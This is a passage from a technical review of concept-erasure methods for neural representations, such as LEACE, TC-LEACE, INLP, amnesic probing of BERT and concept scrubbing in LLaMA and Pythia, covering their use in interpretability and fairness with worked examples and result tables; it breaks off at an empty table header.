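He and colleagues show that no linear map can avoid this problem. They distinguish two ways of learning a person's gender. *Imputation* is guessing gender from profession without seeing the vector, such as guessing "woman" for a nurse. *Conditional leakage* is the information about gender that the vector adds for someone who already knows the profession. An eraser that removed all linear conditional leakage would make c₀ and c₁ zero.

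The covariance formula holds for any vectors, including edited ones. If gender is linearly guarded, its left side is zero, so for the edited vectors

(1 − q)c₀ + qc₁ = −q(1 − q)(μ₁ − μ₀)(ρ₁ − ρ₀).

If gender and profession are associated, ρ₁ − ρ₀ is nonzero. If the edited vectors carry linear information about profession, μ₁ − μ₀ is also nonzero. The right side is then nonzero, so c₀ and c₁ can't both be zero. Gender can therefore be linearly guarded overall or within each profession, but not both, unless the vectors lose their linear information about profession.

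The same conflict arises with nonlinear erasure. Suppose that edited vectors revealed nothing about gender, either overall or among people in the same profession. Women and men in the same profession would then have the same distribution of vectors. In the example, 80% of the women and 20% of the men are nurses, and the rest are surgeons, so the two genders' overall distributions would mix the nurse and surgeon distributions in different proportions. These mixtures can be identical only if the nurse and surgeon distributions are identical, in which case the vectors reveal nothing about profession. Fairness researchers know this as the conflict between statistical parity and equalized odds. A nonlinear eraser that hid gender perfectly overall and kept some information about profession would therefore leave gender partly recoverable within professions.

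Gender can sometimes be recovered from an edited vector even when it has no association with profession. Suppose gender and profession are set by independent fair coin tosses, and the edited vector records only whether the two tosses matched. Gender can't be predicted from the vector alone, but it can be determined exactly from the vector and the profession together.

The conflict also reduces performance on the task, which He and colleagues measure with AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a random positive example above a random negative one (0.5 is chance). Suppose a linear task score has a normal distribution with the same spread in all four groups, and that, within each gender, nurses score Δ standard deviations above surgeons. Let β be the share of nurses among women minus their share among men. Guardedness then lowers the women's scores by βΔ relative to those of men in the same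 profession. For a woman nurse and a man surgeon, the AUROC becomes Φ((1 − β)Δ/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a man nurse and a woman surgeon, it becomes Φ((1 + β)Δ/√2). With Δ = 2 and β = 0.6, these are 0.71 and 0.99, whereas both would be 0.92 without the shift. Whenever β is positive, pairs of the first kind, whose AUROC falls, outnumber pairs of the second kind, whose AUROC rises.

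### Erasing within each label

He and colleagues instead propose task-conditional LEACE (TC-LEACE), which computes c₀ and c₁ from data labelled with both the concept and the task, projects them out in whitened space, and undoes the whitening. This removes at most two directions. Once fitted, the eraser is a single fixed map that can be applied to a new vector without either label.

In the example, c₀ and c₁ both point along the first coordinate. TC-LEACE removes that direction and leaves the second coordinate unchanged, so nurses and surgeons stay 4 apart, and women and men in the same profession have equal means. But a linear probe can still predict gender overall, because it can predict profession.

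The main test used 19,237 chest radiographs from a hospital in Dunedin, New Zealand. The task was to detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, and the concept was the presence of a chest tube, which means the patient has had invasive treatment. About 88% of the images with a tube showed a pneumothorax, against 11% of those without, so β is about 0.77. Someone who knew only the diagnosis could detect tubes with an AUROC of 0.886. The vectors came from RAD-DINO, a network trained on chest radiographs. The attackers were trained and tested on different patients from those used to fit the erasers.

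| AUROC | No erasure | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tube, from the vector alone | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Tube, among patients with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| The same, linear attacker only | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Pneumothorax, linear probe | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Pneumothorax, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

After LEACE, the vectors still disclose more than the diagnosis, since an attacker could detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis with an AUROC of 0.771. LEACE nevertheless passes two common checks here. A linear probe fitted and tested on the eraser's own data scored exactly 0.5, and an attacker with only the vector scored 0.804, lower than the 0.886 for someone who knew only the diagnosis.

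LEACE also made pneumothorax much harder for a linear probe to detect, and 73% of that loss came from comparisons between patients with a tube and patients without one. TC-LEACE avoided about three quarters of the loss without measurably increasing overall leakage within diagnoses. TC-LEACE looks worse than LEACE when judged by the vector alone (0.857 against 0.804), because that measure includes what the diagnosis already reveals.

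He and colleagues checked whether errors in estimating the means explained some of LEACE's leakage within diagnoses by fitting each eraser to the same vectors it was then applied to. After LEACE, a linear attacker reached 0.564 among patients without pneumothorax and 0.530 among those with it, compared with 0.502 and 0.483 after TC-LEACE. Part of the leakage is therefore due to LEACE's target rather than to estimation error. On new patients, TC-LEACE's guarantee was only approximate, and the linear attacker did slightly better against it than against LEACE. Only about 100 of the 170 images showing a tube without a pneumothorax were available each time to estimate one of the two directions.

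A more aggressive edit uses each patient's own tube label to subtract the average difference between images with and without tubes, as oracle LEACE does for a concept with two values. This made tubes easier to detect within diagnoses, raising a neural network's AUROC from 0.877 to 0.944. The example of nurses and surgeons again shows how this can happen. The average woman and man differ by (0.4, 2.4), mostly because of profession, whereas women and men in the same profession differ by only (0.625, 0). Subtracting the first difference from the second leaves (0.225, −2.4), which makes gender within a profession much easier to detect.

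SPLICE made no practical difference. With newly trained linear models, its results were within 0.009 of LEACE's, as the nurse example would suggest.

### Eighty-five pairs of facial attributes

One medical pair can't show how the effects depend on the strength of the association, so He and colleagues took 100 pairs of attributes from CelebA, such as *smiling* as the task and *high cheekbones* as the concept. The 85 pairs with enough images of every combination of the two attributes had absolute values of β from 0 to 0.684. The vectors came from four general-purpose image networks.

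After LEACE, attackers who knew the task label could predict the concept with an average AUROC between 0.860 and 0.900, depending on the network. Most of this is nonlinear leakage, which LEACE doesn't claim to prevent. Linear leakage is smaller but grows with the strength of the association. For CLIP, a linear attacker reached an AUROC of 0.579 on average and 0.619 among the most strongly associated third of pairs.

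LEACE also caused a small average loss in comparisons between people with and without the concept, from 0.011 to 0.014 for a linear task probe. In the most strongly associated third of pairs, the loss rose to between 0.031 and 0.039. The formula above, applied to the unedited vectors, predicted each pair's loss with an average error of about 0.003, so one can estimate the loss before erasing anything.

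TC-LEACE removed about two thirds of this loss in the third of pairs with the strongest associations. In the third with the weakest associations, it was very slightly worse than LEACE, since it may remove two directions where LEACE removes one. He and colleagues had predicted in advance that TC-LEACE would reduce the loss across all the pairs, but that prediction failed once they corrected for running twelve tests. The evidence for TC-LEACE therefore comes from strongly associated pairs, and mainly from one hospital's data.

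### When "gender" is the right name

To tell whether an eraser removed gender or a correlated attribute such as profession, one has to know how strongly each such attribute is associated with gender in the data and how much it changes the vectors. The edited vectors and the success of the erasure are not enough to tell. The product of the two quantities gives the attribute's share of the erased direction, so that share is zero in a balanced dataset, however much the attribute changes the vectors. When Holstege and colleagues trained on Waterbirds data with no association between bird and background, INLP, R-LACE, LEACE and JSE all came within 0.3 percentage points of one another, and of using no eraser, in worst-group accuracy.

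Balancing requires labels for the other attribute and enough examples of the rare combinations, and it does nothing about unlabelled attributes. In the laptop example that Ravfogel and colleagues used to introduce identification, one manufacturer might make most of the silver laptops. The erased "colour" direction would then be partly a manufacturer direction. Their requirement that other information survive (low interference) might not expose this, because the manufacturer could still be predictable from other directions. A better check is whether silver and black laptops from the same manufacturer differ along the erased direction.

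Even with complete labels, someone must decide which associations belong to a concept. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters have to make this decision because they want to remove gender *bias* from a language model while preserving grammatical gender. If "gender" includes the jobs that women and men tend to hold, then LEACE's direction is a gender direction. If it means what distinguishes women from men in the same job, the direction in the nurse example mostly represents something else.

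## Whether the model used what was removed

Even if an eraser has removed exactly the information that distinguishes women from men in the same job, the model may never have used that information. Researchers therefore put the edited vectors back into the model and check whether its output changes.

Most of these experiments erase grammatical properties, such as part of speech, because grammar plausibly helps a language model predict words, which is its main task.

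### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, applied this test to BERT. The procedure has five steps:

1. Train a linear probe to predict a property, such as part of speech, from BERT's final vectors. If the probe fails, there is nothing to erase.
2. Run INLP until a new probe is at most one percentage point better than always naming the most common label.
3. Pass the edited vectors to the layer that turns them into word predictions, and measure how often BERT still predicts the right word.
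4. Go back to the original vectors, remove the same number of randomly chosen directions, and measure again. If this does as much damage, the drop in step 3 is no evidence that BERT used the property.
5. Attach to each edited vector 32 numbers that encode the property's true label, and retrain the prediction layer. If accuracy returns, the missing property is enough to explain the damage. If it doesn't, INLP has removed something else as well. Elazar and colleagues call this the selectivity control.

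The test has two settings. In the masked setting, a blank replaces the word BERT has to predict. In the unmasked setting, the word stays in the input, so the task is much easier, and BERT predicts 94% of words correctly before any edit. The table shows the unmasked results, in per cent.

| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy | Word accuracy after INLP | After random removal | After INLP, with true labels added |
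|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation (dependency label) | 738 | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 | 73.8 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 585 | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 | 92.7 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 264 | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 | 97.3 |
| Type of named entity | 133 | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 | 96.1 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 | 97.0 |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 | 96.9 |

Elazar and colleagues conclude that grammatical relations, parts of speech and named entities matter for predicting words, but phrase boundaries don't, at least at this last step. Phrase boundaries are the study's clearest case of information that is easy to find but has no apparent use. A probe could tell whether a word starts a phrase with 85% accuracy, against 59% for always guessing the same answer, yet erasing this information very slightly improved BERT's predictions.

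They also report that probe accuracy and importance were uncorrelated across the six properties (rank correlation about 0.09). This is weaker evidence than the phrase-boundary result, because with only six properties the correlation would have to be close to 0.9 to be statistically significant.

The sizes of the drops are hard to interpret. In both settings, ranking the properties by damage gives the same order as ranking them by the number of directions INLP removed. Properties that take more directions to erase may matter more, but the order would be the same if removing more directions simply did more harm. For this reason, Elazar and colleagues decline to rank the properties by importance.

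Accuracy by part of speech is more informative than the totals. In the masked setting, erasing the 12 part-of-speech tags lowered accuracy on determiners (words like *the*) from 82% to 17% and on conjunctions from 78% to 4%, but on nouns only from 43% to 34%. Random removal left accuracy on determiners at 84%. We would expect this pattern if BERT had lost part-of-speech information in particular, because knowing that a word is a determiner leaves only a few candidates, while knowing that it is a noun leaves thousands. In sentences that Elazar and colleagues inspected, BERT's predictions changed from *and*, *of* and *a* to *rotate*, *say* and *final*. In 12,700 places that called for a determiner, conjunction or punctuation mark, BERT predicted a noun or verb 200 times before the erasure and 3,982 times after.

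### The size of the effect depends on the eraser

INLP removes many more directions than linear guardedness requires, so some of this damage may be unrelated to grammar. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeats the test with erasers that remove fewer directions. For each label, Mean Projection removes the direction from the average of all other examples to the average of the examples with that label. The table gives word accuracy in the unmasked setting, in per cent.

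| Edit | Grammatical relation | Part of speech, 45 tags | Part of speech, 12 tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.1 | 94.1 | 94.1 |
| INLP | 8.7 | 14.6 | 73.0 |
| As many random directions as INLP | 4.7 | 4.9 | 90.2 |
| Mean Projection | 79.5 | 65.4 | 86.9 |
| As many random directions as Mean Projection | 94.0 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| LEACE | 86.8 | 71.0 | 90.2 |
| As many random directions as LEACE | 93.7 | 94.0 | 94.0 |

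After each of the three erasures, linear probes were at most 3.5 points better than a constant guess. By that standard the erasers were about equally successful, but they lead to very different estimates of how much BERT relies on grammatical relations. Word accuracy fell by 85 points with INLP, 15 with Mean Projection and 7 with LEACE.

Mean Projection and LEACE remove the same directions and differ only in how far they move each vector along them. Because BERT's prediction layer stayed fixed, this difference made grammatical relations appear twice as important under Mean Projection as under LEACE. A drop in accuracy therefore depends on both the concept removed and how it was removed, and LEACE's smaller figure is the more believable estimate.

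Adding the true labels back brought accuracy to 96.6–96.8% after Mean Projection or LEACE, but only to 87.1% for grammatical relations after INLP. The Mean Projection and LEACE figures exceed the original 94.1% because the labels give BERT extra information. Elazar and colleagues found that attaching them to *unedited* vectors raises accuracy by three to four points. The control also retrains the prediction layer, which might repair some damage without any labels. A fairer comparison would also retrain the layer on the erased vectors alone.

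These results come from BERT only, with one reported run per experiment, but they fit the pattern of errors in the original study. After LEACE erased the 12 tags, accuracy fell by 68 points on determiners and 60 on conjunctions but did not fall on nouns or verbs, though the samples were apparently small.

### What the random control controls for

For two of the three properties, removing random directions hurt BERT more than INLP did. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues conclude that INLP can't establish a causal link between a property and BERT's behaviour. Their conclusion is reasonable, but the control is partly at fault.

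The random control removed as many directions as INLP but deleted far more dimensions. For grammatical relations, it removed 779 random directions from vectors of 768 numbers, which leaves nothing, and for the 45 tags it removed 765, which leaves three dimensions. An accuracy of 4.7% is what BERT scores with an empty vector. INLP deleted fewer dimensions because many of its directions overlap. In the masked setting, where Dobrzeniecka and colleagues report both figures, 738 INLP directions reduced the number of independent dimensions by only 425.

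The mismatch is reversed for erasers that remove few directions. A few dozen random directions out of 768 usually contain little of the variation in the vectors, while the differences between group means may contain a lot, so random removal can change the vectors less than targeted removal does. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between original and edited vectors, which is 1 when an edit leaves a vector's direction unchanged. For grammatical relations in the masked setting, it was 0.97 after random removal and 0.89 after LEACE. In all nine comparisons, covering three properties and three erasers, the edit that changed the vectors more, whether targeted or random, also reduced BERT's accuracy more.

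The size of the edit could therefore explain some of the apparent effect of removing grammatical information. It doesn't easily explain why the damage is so much greater for determiners and conjunctions than for nouns. A better control would remove random directions that change the vectors by the same amount, or the directions of an unrelated concept.

### Later layers can recover what an eraser removed

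All the edits described so far changed BERT's final vectors. When an eraser removes a property earlier in the network, the remaining layers may restore it. To check, Elazar and colleagues erased a property at one layer, ran the rest of BERT, and trained new probes on each later layer.

In the unmasked setting, probes on later layers could easily recover parts of speech after erasure. Their accuracy was only 6 to 13 percentage points lower than without erasure when the erasure was at any of the first seven layers, and 17 to 46 points lower when it was at a higher layer. The lower layers mattered more in the masked setting, where no later probe exceeded 42% accuracy after parts of speech were erased from the second layer.

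Recovery is possible because INLP removes only linear information, and a nonlinear layer can make what is left detectable by a linear probe. Elazar and colleagues also left the vectors of BERT's special marker tokens unedited, so later layers may have picked up some information from those.

If erasing a concept at one layer leaves the output unchanged, the model may still use the concept, because it may have rebuilt it or read it from a redundant copy. For example, erasing phrase boundaries from BERT's final vectors had no effect in the unmasked setting. In the masked setting, however, erasing them from the middle layers hurt word prediction more than random removal did, though only slightly for phrase starts. BERT as a whole therefore does use phrase boundaries, even though its final step does not.

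Recovery also complicates any claim about where a network uses a concept. Belrose and colleagues erased parts of speech from one layer of BERT at a time, in the unmasked setting. LEACE had only a mild effect until layer 8 and its largest effect at layer 11, so they suggest that the causal effect of part of speech is concentrated there. INLP had its largest effect at layer 6. The peak at layer 11 might also occur because BERT has only 12 layers, which leaves the network almost no opportunity to repair the loss after an erasure at layer 11. The network could still use parts of speech just as much in earlier layers.

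### Erasing a concept from every layer

One way to prevent recovery is to erase the concept again at each layer, which Belrose and colleagues call *concept scrubbing*. The erasers have to be fitted in order, because erasing at one layer changes the vectors that reach the next, and an eraser fitted to the next layer of the unedited model might no longer equalise the group means. The procedure fits LEACE at the first layer, applies it, runs the edited vectors through to the second layer, fits LEACE there, and repeats this up to the last layer.

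They scrubbed parts of speech from LLaMA and Pythia, two families of language models that predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). An automatic tagger supplied the labels. As a control, they removed a random subspace of the same dimension at every layer. The table gives the prediction loss in bits per byte, where lower is better. The last column is the loss from predicting tokens by their frequency alone.

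| Model | No edit | Random removal | LEACE | Frequency only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 2.66 |

Random removal barely affected the models, but scrubbing part-of-speech information at least doubled every model's loss. Belrose and colleagues take this as strong evidence that language models rely heavily on linearly encoded part-of-speech information. They note that the orthogonal eraser, which does more damage, would have led them to overestimate that reliance.

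LEACE may also lead to an overestimate. Three of the Pythia models ended up with a higher loss than the frequency baseline, which requires no knowledge of grammar or context. A model that had lost only its knowledge of grammar should do at least as well as that baseline, so something besides the missing information must have raised their loss. Most likely, their layers received vectors unlike any in training, and the errors built up from layer to layer. The LLaMA results are easier to interpret as a loss of information because they stay well below the baseline.

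Part of speech is also a very broad concept, and almost any sentence depends on it. Belrose and colleagues would like to see concept scrubbing tried on much narrower concepts, to check whether the model's behaviour changes as one would predict.

### Removing a value and replacing it

Removing a concept may inherently produce vectors unlike those the model normally processes. Canby and colleagues compared INLP and R-LACE with *counterfactual* edits, which change a concept to its other value instead of deleting it. BERT had to choose the verb in sentences such as "the boy with the keys ___ the door". The correct verb is *locks*, which agrees with the singular subject *boy*, not the nearer plural *keys*.

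They edited the subject's number in the vector at the blank, then tested the result with neural-network probes trained on unedited vectors. An edit is *complete* if the probe for the subject's number gives the intended answer, which for removal means equal probabilities for singular and plural. It is *selective* if the probe for the other noun's number gives the same probabilities as before the edit. Completeness and selectivity are each scored from 0 to 1. The table shows results for BERT's last layer, at the edit strength that best balanced the two scores for each method.

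| Edit | What it does to the subject's number | Completeness | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep (linear) | Switches it | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| FGSM (nonlinear) | Switches it | 0.89 | 0.40 |
| INLP | Removes it | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| R-LACE | Removes it | 0.30 | 0.78 |

AlterRep uses the same classifiers as INLP, but INLP moves a vector onto the boundary between singular and plural, while AlterRep pushes it across to the other side. AlterRep scored three times as high on completeness and made BERT choose the wrong verb almost every time. The two removal methods had the lowest combined score at nearly every layer. Canby and colleagues did not include LEACE, but they suspect that the problem is removal in general. Changing *boy* to *boys* gives another English sentence, and a switched vector can resemble that sentence's vector. But no English sentence has a subject without number, so an erased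 vector is unlike any that the model or the probe has processed.

However, a low completeness score doesn't by itself show that the information survived the erasure, because the score compares each individual prediction with fifty-fifty. Suppose that after an erasure the probe predicts "singular" with certainty for half of the sentences and "plural" with certainty for the other half, regardless of the subject's actual number. Its predictions then contain no information about that number, but the completeness score is 0.

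A network trained on ordinary vectors may respond to a vector from which grammatical number has been erased as though the subject were definitely singular or plural. This is a problem for amnesic probing, which is meant to show what a model does without a piece of information, because the later layers may use a wrong value instead.

AlterRep's larger effect on BERT's verbs also needs careful interpretation, because an edit that turns singular into plural can make every answer wrong, while an edit that leaves BERT choosing at random between two verbs should still leave about half the answers right. A counterfactual edit adds information to the vector as well as removing it, which raises a different problem for claims about location.

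### Steering from random places

Adding information to one part of a model can change a behaviour that the part had nothing to do with. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) demonstrated this with truthfulness. It started from an earlier method, inference-time intervention, which trains a probe on each of the 1,024 attention heads of the language model Alpaca-7B to distinguish truthful answers from untruthful ones. (An attention head is a component that carries information from one word's vector to another's.) The method picks the 16 heads with the most accurate probes and, as the model generates text, adds to each head's output a vector that points from the average untruthful answer to the average truthful one.

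Wang and Veitch tested the model on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often get wrong, and scored its answers for being both truthful and informative. Edits at the 16 probed heads did much better than the same kind of edit at randomly chosen heads, which often had no noticeable effect. The difference was highly significant over 16 random draws, so by the usual standard the localization looked successful.

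But the added vectors came from the same data as the probes, so they might have been poor vectors for the other heads. Wang and Veitch therefore searched for the best edit at each location by training on pairs of truthful and untruthful answers. With these optimised edits, editing the 16 probed heads worked about as well as fine-tuning the output weights of all the model's attention layers. Editing the same random sets of heads that had failed before often worked about as well too.

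Editing sixteen heads might be enough to produce almost any behaviour, so Wang and Veitch also edited heads one at a time. Of 24 heads chosen at random, 5 were as effective as fine-tuning throughout the model, and none of the 5 had an accurate probe. They conclude that a successful edit provides little or no evidence that the edited location encodes the behaviour. The heads chosen by probing kept a small advantage only on multiple-choice questions, which test the probabilities a model gives to ready-made answers, not what it writes.

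An edit at a single head is less local than it sounds, however. At each step it adds

(a·o) W_h b_h

to the main stream of vectors between layers. Here b_h is the learned vector for head h, and W_h is the matrix through which that head's output enters the stream. The strength of the edit is a·o, where a is a list of learned weights and o contains the outputs of all 32 heads in the layer. The edit acts through one head but can respond to what the other 31 are doing. This makes it less surprising that one randomly chosen head is enough, though it doesn't rescue the claim that the probed heads are special.

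An earlier paper, *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), found a similar mismatch for facts. It used causal tracing to locate 652 facts in GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters. The method adds noise to the subject of a sentence, such as "the Space Needle", until the model can no longer complete "is in the city of" with "Seattle". It then restores the original vectors at a few neighbouring layers. If this brings back much of the right answer's probability, those layers were carrying the fact.

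Contrary to what one would expect, tracing a fact to a layer did not show which layer's weights to change in order to replace the fact with a false one. At layer 6, the default for the main editing method in the study, facts that tracing located there were slightly harder to rewrite (a correlation of −0.13), and at most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The layer edited explained 94.7% of the variation in an edit's success, and adding the tracing result raised this to only 94.8%. Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact, so an edit at one layer can override what the model has stored at another.

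They also tried erasing facts by changing the weights to make the true answer less likely. Tracing predicted the success of these edits no better. Across all the kinds of edit they tested, it explained at most an additional 3.2% of the variation in success.

### How far this applies to erasure

These findings don't transfer directly to concept erasure. Wang and Veitch trained a vector to produce truthful answers and then inserted it, so a head could start steering truthfulness without having played any part in it before. A successful steering edit therefore doesn't show that the model's computation depended on what was edited. An eraser such as LEACE applies a fixed function to the existing vector, so the result can't contain information that the original lacked. If removing one set of directions makes the model worse at something, and removing comparable sets doesn't, then the model's computation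 depended on the first set in some way.

The fact-erasure experiment of Hase and colleagues is closer to concept erasure because it aimed to remove a behaviour, but it optimised weights, which can add a competing answer as well as delete the true one. It shows that the layer where a fact seems to be stored need not be the best one to edit for suppressing it, but it doesn't show that projecting out directions at arbitrary layers would also suppress the fact.

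The warning about controls does apply to amnesic probing, which compares removing the concept's directions with removing random ones. The probed heads also beat random heads by a wide margin, until Wang and Veitch optimised the edits. The equivalent of optimising the edits would be to search, without grammatical labels, for 41 directions whose removal lowers BERT's word accuracy as much as LEACE's removal of grammatical relations does. Such directions very probably exist, since BERT needs much besides grammar to predict words. The drop in accuracy can show that BERT needed something in the part LEACE removed, but not that this is the only part whose removal would have had that effect.

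An eraser can cause new behaviour even though it cannot add information. In the two-dimensional example from the beginning, LEACE turned (a, b) into (b, b), so a later layer that used to respond to a will now respond to b. Erasure also caused new behaviour when BERT put nouns and verbs where *and* or *the* belongs, and when the scrubbed Pythia models did worse than a table of word frequencies. Only BERT's errors are good evidence that the model relied on the concept, because they are the specific errors one would predict from the loss of parts of speech. Almost any large edit could cause a general collapse like Pythia's.

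### Erasure as a score for sparse autoencoders

Some researchers use erasure to evaluate sparse autoencoders, another tool for interpreting models. These networks rewrite a model's internal vector as a long list of numbers called features, most of them zero for any one input, and then rebuild the vector from the list. Researchers hope each feature corresponds to a concept people can understand. The standard scores measure how well the model still predicts text when it runs on the rebuilt vectors, and how few features are active at once. An autoencoder could do well on both even if its features matched no recognisable concept.

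*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) uses concept-erasure tasks to measure progress in autoencoders, not to find a better erasure method. The reasoning is that if an autoencoder has separated a concept from the others, changing the autoencoder's features for that concept should change the model's behaviour on it without disturbing much else.

*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (2025) defines perfect concept removal for a model that assigns each input to a concept. The edited model must change its answer for every input it used to assign to the target concept and keep its answer for every other input. In practice, both ordinary neurons and autoencoder features often respond to several concepts, with overlapping ranges of activation. The paper's method therefore suppresses an activation strongly if its value is typical of the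 target concept alone, and only mildly if other concepts produce similar values, rather than switching the feature off completely.

A high score by this definition means that editing those features suppresses the concept selectively, and it is a sensible basis for comparing two autoencoders trained on the same model. It does not measure erasure in the sense of guardedness, because it depends on the outputs of one fixed model. An edit that made a profession classifier label every nurse a surgeon, and changed nothing else, would get a perfect score for erasing "nurse", but a new probe might still easily identify the nurses from the edited vectors. A high score also does not show that the model itself encodes the concept in those features, since an edit elsewhere might change the same outputs.

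## The case for erasure as bias mitigation

People who erase gender or race from a model to make its decisions fairer don't need to know where the model encodes these concepts. They argue that a classifier cannot use information its input does not contain. If a profession classifier receives only edited vectors that carry no information about gender, its predictions cannot depend on gender.

Belrose and colleagues base this argument on the data processing inequality, a theorem which implies that no computation on a vector can add information about gender that the vector lacked. If an edited vector is statistically independent of gender, then so is any decision computed using only that vector, and women and men receive each decision at the same rate. This guarantee also covers classifiers not yet built, which is useful when one organisation publishes representations and others build on them.

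This strongest form of the argument assumes complete erasure. With a weaker eraser, how much of the argument still holds depends on how one defines fairness.

### Measures of bias

*Statistical parity* holds if the share of people who receive each decision is the same in every group. *Equalized odds* requires equal shares only among people with the same true label. For example, female surgeons must be as likely as male surgeons to be labelled surgeons, and the same must hold between women and men who are not surgeons.

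Suppose a classifier reads the biographies of 1,000 women and 1,000 men.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Surgeons | 100 | 400 |
| Surgeons labelled "surgeon" | 60 | 320 |
| Others labelled "surgeon" by mistake | 18 | 12 |
| Everyone labelled "surgeon" | 78 | 332 |

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of surgeons whom the classifier recognises, which is 0.60 for women and 0.80 for men. The *TPR gap* for women is their rate minus the men's, or −0.20. This gap violates equalized odds, even though the classifier mislabels the same share of non-surgeons, 2%, in both genders. The classifier also violates statistical parity, since it labels 7.8% of the women and 33.2% of the men as surgeons. If it recognised 80% of the women surgeons, equalized odds would hold, but statistical parity would still fail (9.8% against 33.2%).

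A TPR gap can make an existing imbalance worse. Women are 20% of the surgeons in this example but only 16% of those the classifier correctly identifies. A recruiter who used the classifier to find surgeons would see a smaller share of women than the profession has.

To summarise the gaps across many professions, researchers usually report their root mean square (RMS), the square root of the average squared gap. Squaring prevents a gap in favour of men among surgeons from cancelling one in favour of women among nurses.

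Word vectors make no decisions, so their bias has to be measured differently. The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan introduced in 2017, compares two sets of words, such as men's and women's names, with two sets of attributes, such as career and family words. Each name's score is its average cosine similarity to the career words minus its average cosine similarity to the family words. The test statistic is the total score of the men's names minus that of the women's names. To check whether the result could be due to chance, one repeatedly reassigns the names to two groups at random and counts how often the statistic is at least as large as the original.

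### What linear guardedness implies

A linear eraser guarantees something weaker than independence, but the guarantee is directly about fairness. Belrose and colleagues prove that a representation is linearly guarded exactly when every linear predictor satisfies statistical parity, in the sense of equal average outputs across groups. A linear score w·x + b has average w·E[X | Z = z] + b in group z, because expectation is linear. Linear guardedness makes the mean vector the same in every group, so the average score is the same too. Conversely, if every linear score has the same average in every group, the mean vectors must be equal, since each coordinate of the vector is itself a linear score.

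This guarantee is substantial when people receive the score itself. For example, a linear model that set salary offers from guarded vectors would offer women and men the same pay on average, whatever its training data.

Most decisions apply a threshold to the score, and the guarantee can fail at that step. Suppose four women each score 5, and four men score 8, 8, 8 and −4. Both groups average 5, but an employer who interviews everyone above 6 will see three men and no women. Equal averages are enough when the scores in both groups are normally distributed with the same spread, because the two distributions are then identical. In practice the guarantee may hold roughly at many thresholds, but the algebra doesn't ensure it. The guarantee also doesn't cover nonlinear classifiers, which can use the information about gender that a linear eraser leaves behind.

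Equal averages over everyone do not guarantee equalized odds, because the averages for women and men can still differ within a profession such as nursing. For this reason, Ravfogel and colleagues trained each INLP probe within a single profession. If the women's and men's mean vectors matched within every profession, then by the argument above, every linear score would have equal averages for women and men in the same profession, which would be a linear version of equalized odds. When gender and profession are associated, though, the user generally has to choose between equal means within professions and equal means overall.

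### From word vectors to decisions about people

In 2016, Bolukbasi and colleagues treated bias as a property of the word vectors themselves and edited the vectors so that programs built on them would not inherit stereotypes.

Ravfogel and colleagues tested INLP on word vectors with three versions of WEAT. Before the edit, men's and women's names differed strongly in their associations with career and family, with mathematics and art, and with science and art. Afterwards, none of these differences was statistically significant (p-values of 0.855, 0.302 and 0.761). The strong associations had gone, though a non-significant result doesn't prove that no association remains.

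They then moved from vectors to classifiers, with a procedure for making an existing neural network fairer:

1. Train the network on its task as usual.
2. Run INLP on the vectors that enter its last layer, which is linear.
3. Freeze everything else and retrain the last layer on the edited vectors.

The new last layer is trained only on guarded vectors. The paper says the layer therefore "cannot take Z into account when making its predictions", and describes this as "ensuring fair classification". Elsewhere it makes the more careful claim that its notion of fairness, obliviousness, should correlate with measures such as equalized odds but does not guarantee them.

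The first test of the procedure varied how strongly the task was associated with the concept. The task was to classify tweets as happy or sad, and the concept was race, with dialect as the dataset's proxy for it. Half of the tweets were in African American English and half in Standard American English. The experimenters changed only the shares of African American English among the happy and the sad tweets, which always added up to 100%.

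| Share among happy tweets | Accuracy before | Accuracy after INLP | TPR gap before | TPR gap after INLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| 60% | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| 70% | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| 80% | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.15 |

The original classifier's gap grew with the association between dialect and sentiment, as one would expect if the classifier was using dialect to guess sentiment. INLP reduced the gap most where the association was strongest. It also lowered accuracy there by 17 points, but part of the lost accuracy had probably come from using dialect, since dialect alone predicts sentiment correctly 80% of the time in data with an 80% share. In the balanced data, where dialect doesn't help predict sentiment, the classifier still had a gap of 0.19, and INLP hardly reduced it.

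The second test used the biographies and their 28 professions, and compared three representations of each biography: word counts, the sum of its words' FastText vectors, and BERT's vector. The last two columns give the correlation between a profession's TPR gap for women and the percentage of women in it. A high correlation means the classifier recognises women more reliably than men in professions where most people are women, and less reliably where most are men.

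| Representation | Accuracy before (%) | After INLP (%) | RMS TPR gap before | After INLP | Correlation before | After INLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
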